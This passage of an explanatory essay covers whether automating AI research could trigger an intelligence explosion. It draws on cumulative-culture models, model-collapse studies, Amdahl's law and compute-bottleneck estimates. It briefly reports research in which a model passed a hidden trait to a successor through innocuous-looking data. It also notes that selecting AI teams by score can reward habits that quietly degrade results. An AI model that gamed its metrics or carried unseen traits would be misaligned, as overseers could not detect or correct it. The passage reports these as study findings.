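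Measuring success is harder than copying. Suppose a team succeeds at half its tasks, and a new arrangement would raise that to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to run almost 10,000 tasks with each arrangement. For an improvement of 10 percentage points, about 400 with each would be enough. This is easy if a task takes a minute and a computer can score it, but very hard if each task is a month of research. Testing more arrangements at once also makes it easier to mistake luck for improvement. If 20 equally good ones each attempted 100 tasks, the luckiest would seem about 9 percentage points better than the average.

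The company also has to decide what to reward. If it kept the teams that finished the most experiments, it would soon have teams that ran small, safe ones. Human organizations make the same mistake, but they copy their successful teams poorly, which limits the harm. When copying is accurate, each round of selection preserves and adds to whatever raises the score, including habits that make the results worse in ways the score does not measure. Restoring an old version helps only if somebody notices the problem.

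An AI team would also have to work with people who change more slowly. Engelbart's laboratory needed agency funding and interest from outside users, but it lost the funding and never attracted much interest. An AI company's customers, regulators and staff need to understand how its teams work well enough to rely on them. If the teams reorganized themselves every week, these people might not keep up. Restoring the agents from a backup would not undo mistakes that had already affected them, such as money the agents had spent.

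## Loss and limits in the transmission of culture

When Lockheed's experienced workers left, the company lost some of the knowledge it needed to build its own airplane, and a whole society can lose knowledge in much the same way. Most human know-how belongs to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that people have accumulated over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts institutions, language and medicine as cumulative culture, as well as tools. Each generation has to relearn all this, and learners copy imperfectly. A skill improves only if a few learners surpass the people they learned from and others then copy those few. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, think accumulation probably depends far more on preserving knowledge reliably than on refining it efficiently.

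### A critical number of learners

The best-known model of this process comes from the anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled member of the generation before. Most end up worse than their teacher. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works, and the next generation copies the best of them. Henrich derives

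change in average skill per generation = −loss + spread × (0.577 + ln N)

The loss is how far the most common result falls below the teacher's skill, and the spread is how much learners' results differ. A wider spread helps offset the loss because the next generation copies only the best result. A larger number of learners, N, also helps, since the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few.

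Average skill stays constant when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = e^(loss/spread − 0.577)

Skill declines in populations smaller than N*, which rises very steeply with the ratio of loss to spread. This ratio measures how hard a skill is to copy. The table uses three invented ratios and gives changes in skill as multiples of the spread.

| Loss divided by spread | Learners who surpass the teacher | N* | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
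|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,700 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 12 | 1 in 160,000 | 91,000 | −3.1 | −4.7 |

At the critical number of learners, a learner surpasses the teacher slightly more often than once every two generations. With a ratio of 8 and only 800 learners, this happens about once every four generations. In the other generations, the best learner is worse than the old teacher, and everyone in the next generation copies that learner.

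Skill does not grow explosively in the model, even when the population is above N*. A constant population gains the same amount of skill in every generation, and having ten times as many learners adds only 2.3 times the spread to that gain. Progress speeds up only if the population keeps growing.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from Australia at the end of the last Ice Age. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argues that Tasmanians had once known more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from later periods. Fish bones disappear across the island by about 3,800 years ago. Tasmanians later watched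 European sailors catch large numbers of fish and refused to eat any.

About 4,000 people lived on the island at the time of contact. Henrich leaves out children and older people, assumes men and women learned different skills, and estimates about 800 learners for each skill. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians could also learn from people on the mainland. The fall in N after they were cut off would have made hard skills decline while easy ones kept improving, as in the first two rows of the table. Tasmanian stone tools did become smaller and finer during the isolation.

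Some archaeologists had suggested that fishing and warm clothing were not worth the effort in Tasmania's climate. Henrich responds by pointing to the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees farther south and also hunted seals. They fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

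### The dispute over the evidence

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They point out that in most small societies anthropologists have studied, children learn mainly from their parents, not from the best craftsman around. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or whatever most people do, population size makes no difference to skill. People who notice a skill slipping can also practice more, trade for what they need or accept a smaller catch.

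Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, mining ochre and teaching long songs and dances, all of which are harder. Vaesen and colleagues also call Tasmanian bark canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes Tasmanian boats as crude rafts that women often had to pull along while swimming, so the two sides disagree even about what the boats were like.

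Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation for complex tools. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one across 10 groups in Oceania and the other across 45 food-producing societies on several continents. The other six found no effect of population size. Four of these linked complexity only to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail.

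In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but doesn't alter the critical number for any p above zero. Population size stops mattering only when p is zero, and then skill never accumulates. They add that foragers do learn from people other than their parents. The Aka of central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

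Henrich and colleagues give a good reply on the mathematics. Their reply about the eight studies is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute. They say that the number of people who share knowledge matters, and that a census misses this number when neighboring groups are in contact. That is true, but nobody can easily count who learned from whom thousands of years ago. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little depends on it. The Tasmanian case is therefore a doubtful example of a mechanism that probably operates in small, isolated groups.

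### Experiments with groups

Laboratory experiments avoid the need to estimate past population sizes. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video that showed how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net in a computer game, then drew one tool in each of 15 rounds. The net was more complex to draw. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch, and players saw their teammates' designs and scores after each round. Most players began with tools worse than those in the video, but by the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the video, with little difference between those two group sizes. Larger groups were also more likely to keep making both tools.

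Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objected that their method treats group members as independent. He and his coauthors estimated that a single player would end up on the simple task, rather than making nets, 80% of the time. At that rate, 64% of groups of two would have nobody making nets, compared with only 3% of groups of sixteen. The observed results did not differ significantly from this kind of calculation. So large groups may keep a hard skill just because somebody practices it, even if no individual gets better at it.

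Other experiments have had mixed results. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments, by four research teams, in which larger groups did better. They acknowledge that most of these let players combine ideas from several people at once, which Henrich's model does not include. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, found no benefit from a larger population in their own experiment and suspect that the benefit depends on other conditions.

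How people are connected can matter as much as how many there are. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked players to invent a remedy for a virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 people played, in groups of six. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, one opening a series of improvements called path A and the other opening path B. To make the best remedies, a player had to get three steps along both paths and then combine the results.

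In half of the six-person groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs, and from trial 36 a player occasionally visited another pair. None of the fully connected groups reached the third step on both paths, but 58% of the partly connected groups did, and all of those went on to combine the two paths. Players usually copied a success within two trials, so a fully connected group soon had all six people on one path. These groups found their best solution after only 35 trials on average.

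Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required two separate traditions, and they note that copying in their game was easy. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, where players could jump directly to any solution, found that well-connected groups did better. Small isolated groups also risk losing skills that are hard to learn, as in Tasmania. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reports a later model in which accumulation is greatest at an intermediate degree of separation. Hunter-gatherers may come close to this, since they live in small camps that exchange visitors. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study of the BaYaka in central Africa, who used 32 medicinal plants between them, although no single person knew them all.

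### A ceiling on what one person can learn

A large, well-organized population could still stall if each generation had too much to learn. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, added this to Henrich's model by making the loss proportional to the skill already accumulated. If the loss is k times that skill, improvement stops at

maximum skill = (spread / k) × (0.577 + ln N)

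More people raise this ceiling only slightly. A population of a million reaches a ceiling 2.8 times as high as a population of 100.

Mesoudi's second model gives each person a fixed amount of effort for a lifetime. People first copy existing techniques in order, because each depends on the one before, and they can invent something only with the effort they have left:

maximum number of techniques = (lifetime effort − cost of one invention) / cost of copying one technique

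If each person has 1,000 units of effort to spend in a lifetime, and inventing a technique takes 10 units while copying one takes 5, accumulation stops at about 198 techniques because everyone then spends their whole life catching up. Adding people does not help once the population is large enough to find the best technique at each step. Halving the effort needed to copy a technique would double the limit.

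Mesoudi shows that British students learn mathematics in roughly the order people discovered it. They learn algebra between the ages of 11 and 14, calculus between 16 and 18, and measure theory, which dates from around 1900, in a master's course at 22 or later. The master's courses he examined included nothing newer than measure theory.

Yet mathematicians have discovered a great deal since 1900. In the model, everyone has to learn the whole sequence, while real researchers specialize and divide it among themselves. This requires longer training and larger teams, which slow progress gradually but do not stop it. Mesoudi's ceiling is therefore better read as a limit on what one person can know than on what a society can know.

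### Writing, printing and schools

Without writing, a technique can be lost when the last person who knows it dies. A written description can outlast its author, so readers can learn from the best teacher centuries later. Printing produces thousands of identical copies, so errors don't build up as they do when scribes copy each other's copies. Schools teach many children the same basic skills, whatever their parents know.

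These inventions do not preserve everything. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons no longer knew how to make one of its materials. The agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and nearly all the staff who understood it had left. Such cases attract attention because they are rare. The world has libraries and billions of people, which puts it far above the critical number for almost any skill people care about, so lost knowledge cannot explain why growth has failed to accelerate since 1960.

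In Mesoudi's model, printing and the internet are inventions that reduce the effort of copying. When he lets the effort of copying and inventing fall as culture advances, culture grows slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off because he sets a minimum effort. Without that minimum, he notes, learning would become effortless and culture would accumulate forever.

When progress in one field levels off, people can also start another. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that this ability distinguishes human culture. Animals accumulate culture too. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex, as ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) explains, and chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years or longer. But animal cultures affect only a few activities, such as courtship and feeding,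 while human culture keeps expanding into new ones, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. If Morgan and Feldman are right, leveling off in one field is little evidence that culture as a whole will level off.

### Exact copies and scarce variety

An AI company can copy a model's weights, or a file of its notes, without error. One copy is enough to preserve a skill, and a model that nobody has run for ten years will work as well as it did when it was saved, so the Tasmanian mechanism largely disappears. But perfect copying reduces both the loss and the spread in Henrich's equation to zero, so improvement needs a source of variation other than copying mistakes, as it does with identical copies of a team.

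Much of what AI systems pass to one another is text, which changes as it is passed on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts in a chain, each copy working from the previous one's output. The texts drifted toward typical values of properties such as length, difficulty and toxicity. The drift was stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom, so it may be worst in creative work, where variety matters most.

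Training a model on another model's output loses variety in a different way. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents and a model writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces the fact at the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the documents contains it, in which case the successor cannot learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on its predecessor's text for several generations. Rare content vanished first. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text in each generation.

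Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, explain why keeping old data helps. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n times that of the first. If the new output is added to everything that came before, the error grows as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Storage is cheap, so a company can avoid this kind of loss fairly easily.

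A lack of variety is harder to fix, because different models resemble each other. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Models can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made a model favor owls in its answers and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The trait passed on only when both models came from the same original model. A company that trains new models on the output of close relatives could therefore be copying shared faults that it cannot see in the data.

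AI systems can nevertheless accumulate skill across generations. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained agents that could watch the previous generation and then explore on their own. These agents outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite its own program while the underlying language model stayed the same. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The system kept an archive of earlier versions and could build on any of them, and it did worse when it always built on the latest one. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only its current best version would have deleted them.

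Partial separation seems to help groups of AI models as well as groups of people. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues (2024) had models play a game of combining items to create new ones. Groups with changing connections did better than groups in which every model shared everything. This agrees with the finding that ten separate teams of ten AI agents outperformed one team of a hundred.

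### Have intelligence explosions been social?

After Derex's experiment on group size, Henrich told Science News that "it's better to be social than smart". James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas make a similar claim about AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways for minds to work together. Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups, language let people accumulate knowledge, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge outside any one person. They expect the next explosion to come from large societies of people and AI agents rather than from one enormous mind improving itself. These societies would need institutions with checks and balances, as human societies do.

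The history Evans and his coauthors describe fits most of the evidence on cumulative culture, but it cannot rule out an explosion in which individual minds also improve quickly. Nobody has yet seen that happen because, as Yudkowsky points out, human brains have hardly changed. Evans and his coauthors also use "explosion" for any large jump in what a group can do. Writing was such a jump, but it did not by itself make growth accelerate without end.

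If they are right, an AI company would want several groups of agents with different training and only occasional contact. But three different models, each trained on a third of the computing power, would probably all be weaker than a single large one. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, the fully connected groups were ahead for roughly the first half of the trials, so a company racing a competitor and judging by early results would probably have chosen full sharing.

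## Experiments, computing power and waiting time as bottlenecks

However well a company organizes its AI agents, they still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Adding researchers does little to shorten the wait, and when everything else speeds up, the wait takes up most of the schedule. A step or input that limits the speed of the whole process is a bottleneck. This differs from the fishing-out effect, because a field may have plenty of easy ideas left and still move slowly if testing each one takes a year.

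### Amdahl's formula

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If f is the fraction of the original time that gets faster, and S is how many times faster it gets, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Suppose thinking, coding and writing take up 90% of the time in a research project and laboratory work takes up the other 10%. If the thinking, coding and writing become ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 5.3 times as fast. If they become a hundred times as fast, the project becomes 9.2 times as fast, and if they took no time at all, it would be ten times as fast. In the hundredfold case, laboratory work takes up 92% of the remaining time, so much further gain has to come from speeding up that work.

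The limit on the speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work remains. It is 2 if f is 50%, 10 if f is 90%, and 100 if f is 99%. A forecast that AI will do "nearly all" of research therefore leaves the size of the speed-up almost completely open.

### Substitutes and complements

Amdahl's formula applies to steps that a project cannot do without. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. They call them substitutes if one can largely replace the other, as with butter and oil in cooking. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls between these extremes. For two equally important inputs X and Y, the usual formula is

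output = (½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of X times Y. The table shows what happens when X grows and Y stays at 1.

| X | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of X can raise. The column for 0.5 is Amdahl's formula with f at 50%. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, but at exactly 1 the returns to extra X shrink quickly.

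Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but one task's output cannot easily replace another's. They concluded that growth depends less on what an economy already does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. This builds on William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. Farm machinery made food so cheap that farming is now a small part of rich economies, so even a large improvement in farming would add little to their growth.

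The same reasoning helps explain why computers have not made growth explode. Calculation became enormously cheaper in the twentieth century, but researchers and companies also needed many things that computers could not supply, and growth came to depend less on calculation and more on those things.

### Software and drug development

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this idea into a model of research. A laboratory has to complete a range of tasks, some with machines and some with people, and it divides a fixed budget among them to progress as fast as possible. In his main examples, σ is 0.5. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier studied hundreds of fields and found about this value for the typical field, although they compared the people on research teams, not their machines.

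Machines and other non-labor costs make up about a third of research spending. Jones calculates that if all of these machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, while people kept doing the rest, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the other half need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

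Taking over people's tasks helps much more. If infinitely capable AI took over 25% of them, and the existing machines also became infinitely productive, progress would be 4 times as fast. At 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. This is far above Amdahl's tenfold limit because the laboratory can move its budget to the tasks that people still do. Only a tenth of the human work is left, and ten times as many people can work on each remaining task. Together these changes make progress 100 times as fast, and the better machines multiply that by 2.25.

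The second factor of ten is too optimistic for some kinds of work. Ten times as many doctors cannot find out in six months whether patients survive for five years. Amdahl's limit gives the better estimate when the remaining tasks consist mostly of waiting.

To develop a drug, researchers identify a harmful mutation, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, look for a compound that blocks it without serious side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made one of these steps radically faster, but Jones observes that this alone did little to speed up drug design as a whole. In software design, nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and many tests take seconds. He therefore expects that very capable AI could speed up software design enormously and drug development only modestly.

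AI researchers write software, but they often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Training requires expensive chips and can take weeks.

### Are researchers and experiments complements?

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power for the final training of released models. The other 90% went to experiments, mainly training runs that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

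If AI supplied unlimited researchers, the stock of chips could still limit how many ideas they tested. How much this slowed progress would depend on whether better planning could make up for running fewer experiments. If it couldn't, the researchers might soon have more promising ideas than they could test.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the first attempt to estimate this. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected wages, staff numbers, computing power and its price for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As some of these companies are young, this gave 27 yearly observations. They then estimated σ from how the companies responded when compute became cheaper relative to labor:

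log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Their estimate of σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest models, so the number of experiments a company can afford is proportional to

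research compute / compute used to train its frontier models

This time σ was estimated at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

The same history supports both answers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as if they were replacing labor with compute. But their largest models grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies needed such experiments, they kept buying them as the price rose, which suggests that they could not do without them.

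Whitfill and Wu consider a company whose AI systems can fully replace its human researchers but whose stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r, the returns to research effort, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, for instance above 2 if compute and labor matter equally. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow beyond a fixed limit, and progress fades unless new ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

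Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio of nine, not a third. If the true ratio stayed the same, the constant in the equation would absorb the error, but if it changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong. The fixed ratio also means that the second version treats the number of frontier experiments as constant, so its σ depends on how staff numbers moved with relative wages.

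The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. This seems right, and better accounting alone would not settle the matter, because the two versions define an experiment differently.

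### Ways to need fewer large experiments

How much computing power limits AI progress depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If tests on small models reliably predict results in large ones, a company can try many ideas on the chips it already has. One frontier training run uses as much compute as 1,000 experiments a thousandth its size.

Researchers already train a series of small models, fit a curve to how the error falls as compute increases, and use it to predict the error of a much larger model. But some improvements hardly show up in small models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. A company that tested it only in small models could have undervalued it.

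A single improvement in extrapolation would not remove the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a method that always needs only a thousandth of the compute multiplies the number of experiments by 1,000 once. This raises the ceiling but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep raising the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

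More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this doesn't always let a company run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. But if it also uses the method to train a better frontier model, and the models in its experiments have to improve at the same rate, it can only run as many experiments as before. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains alone do not remove the compute bottleneck in this case.

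Some ideas can be tested without training runs. In 2022 researchers used AI to find more efficient ways of multiplying matrices, which makes up much of the computation in neural networks, and anyone can verify such a method with algebra. Better theory could also rule out bad ideas before a company uses compute to test them. It is hard to know how much AI progress could come from theory, because companies with plenty of chips have had little reason to find out.

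A direct test would give similar research teams the same problem but different amounts of compute, then vary the number of researchers instead. Whitfill and Wu plan similar randomized trials. Such trials would be more informative than 27 yearly observations in which models, budgets and staff all grew together.

### Data, people and training runs

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in AI research, and less well in biology.

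As a result, AI might improve rapidly at some things and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop in AI research can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. A company's software could then train models more and more efficiently without the models becoming much better at running a hospital or designing a drug.

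Even within AI research, systems may speed up only some of the work. Suppose training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1 / overall efficiency = 1 / efficiency of part 1 + 1 / efficiency of part 2

If both parts start at 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. When AI makes the second part a hundred times as efficient, overall efficiency rises to 0.99, and further improvement in that part alone cannot raise it above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It could look like the start of an explosion, but progress then stalls until AI can improve the first part too. They think AI may help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

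Tasks left to people can cause the same kind of stall. If AI systems write and run thousands of experiments but people still have to choose the research direction, extra AI labor adds less and less. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so even if the human-only share of tasks shrank fast enough to meet his condition for an explosion, a company could still be short of chips.

The largest training runs can take three months or more. A company can work around this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how much either approach can help, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such long processes would slow an explosion.

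### The time for one trip round the loop

The Jones equation has no term for waiting time, so every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In AI research, however, a company usually has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can contribute to its successor. Ord shows that the length of this cycle, the generation time, largely determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

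Suppose each cycle takes exactly three months, and each improvement is bigger than the last. The first cycle doubles a system's capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. Capability rises 1,024-fold in one year and about 69 billion-fold in two. Because the percentage growth rate keeps rising, capability eventually grows faster than any exponential. But only eight cycles fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite at a finite time, as it would in a true singularity.

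Now suppose that the first cycle takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 months

Infinitely many cycles would fit into half a year, so capability would pass every finite level by then, even if each cycle added only the same small amount. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used a similar example in 1985, in which AI researchers run on chips that they keep making twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

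The cycles also have to shorten quickly enough. If they took 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, their length would approach zero, but the total time would still grow without limit. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote appears only if all the cycles together take a finite time while the improvements add up to an infinite amount, so bigger improvements cannot make up for cycles that shorten too slowly.

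He thinks cycles are very unlikely to get arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades, and developing better methods for a model's main training takes months. An AI system might redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But if the model stays the same, the system would probably soon run out of useful changes to make.

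Amdahl's formula applies within each cycle. If a 90-day cycle consists of 81 days of research work and 9 days of computing, infinitely fast researchers can shorten it to 9 days. To shorten it further, they have to make the computing faster, and some minimum time will probably remain.

Suppose that in the halving example a cycle can never take less than a day, and that each cycle doubles capability. The first seven cycles take about 179 days, and growth speeds up throughout. After that, capability doubles once a day, so growth is very fast but no longer accelerating. Ord finds it plausible that a real explosion would go through similar phases, with steady growth at a human pace, then acceleration, then steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

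Ruling out a vertical asymptote is therefore not very reassuring. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Loops through hardware and the wider economy

Most of the calculations so far hold the stock of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI also improves chip research and the rest of the economy. Better software makes AI more useful, which raises output, and people can invest part of that output in more chips. Those chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, so this feedback through the wider economy can ease the shortage of computing power that slows software research.

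Their condition for explosive growth weighs the combined strength of these loops against diminishing returns, so no single loop has to be strong enough alone. Growth accelerates if a 1% advance in every linked technology and every stock that people can build up, such as chips, in suitable proportions, makes each of them advance more than 1% faster.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI in a form that is easier to calculate. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. In an invented example, 1% more efficient software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up software improvement by 0.5%. The product is 0.4. Dividing by a β of 0.5 to allow for fishing-out gives 0.8, which is below 1, so the software loop would fade by itself. If 1% more capability also raises a company's revenue by 0.5%, and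 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 0.6%, this second loop adds 0.3. The total is then 1.1, which is enough for acceleration.

The amount of automation needed for explosive growth can look surprisingly small. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on their work, Davidson and colleagues report that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that automating 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has had unusually mild diminishing returns. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

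These numbers are based on a σ of exactly 1, as in the middle column of the earlier table, where more of one input always helps. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks from tasks only people can do. Benjamin Jones, who assumes a σ of 0.5, finds that AI has to take over about half of people's research tasks before even a tenfold speed-up is possible. He adds that such limits can apply twice, within each field of research and again in the economy, which needs progress in many fields at once.

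If σ is below 1, AI workers become less valuable as their number grows, and the growth they cause trails off. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth can still happen if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's result for AI research alone. The 13% should therefore be read as the threshold in an economy without bottlenecks. Their finding that loops add up is more durable, because it holds even if the threshold is much higher.

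The loops run at very different speeds, however. A company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually take years because they require new manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates, from judgment rather than measurement, that the chance a loop could sustain acceleration by itself is about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If these estimates are right, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slower ones.

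A successful AI company can get more chips without waiting for new factories by outbidding others for the existing supply. This helps the company run more experiments but leaves others with less computing power. For the industry as a whole, more experiments require more chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them.

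## How strong the feedback loop in AI research is now

AI research differs from drug or chip research because its product can do the research. If an explosion can overcome the usual frictions in any field, it should be able to in this one. Economists have tried to find out whether it can, either by comparing past progress in AI with past research effort to estimate r, the returns to research effort, or by estimating how much current AI systems speed up research.

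### Estimates of r for AI research

Bloom and colleagues' figures gave an r of about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy. The same comparison of growth rates works for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues cite several researchers who have studied its history, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). These researchers concluded that progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed, which means that β is above zero in AI too.

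Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill then estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues use, are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are very wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates would mean if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by

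2^0.39 ≈ 1.31

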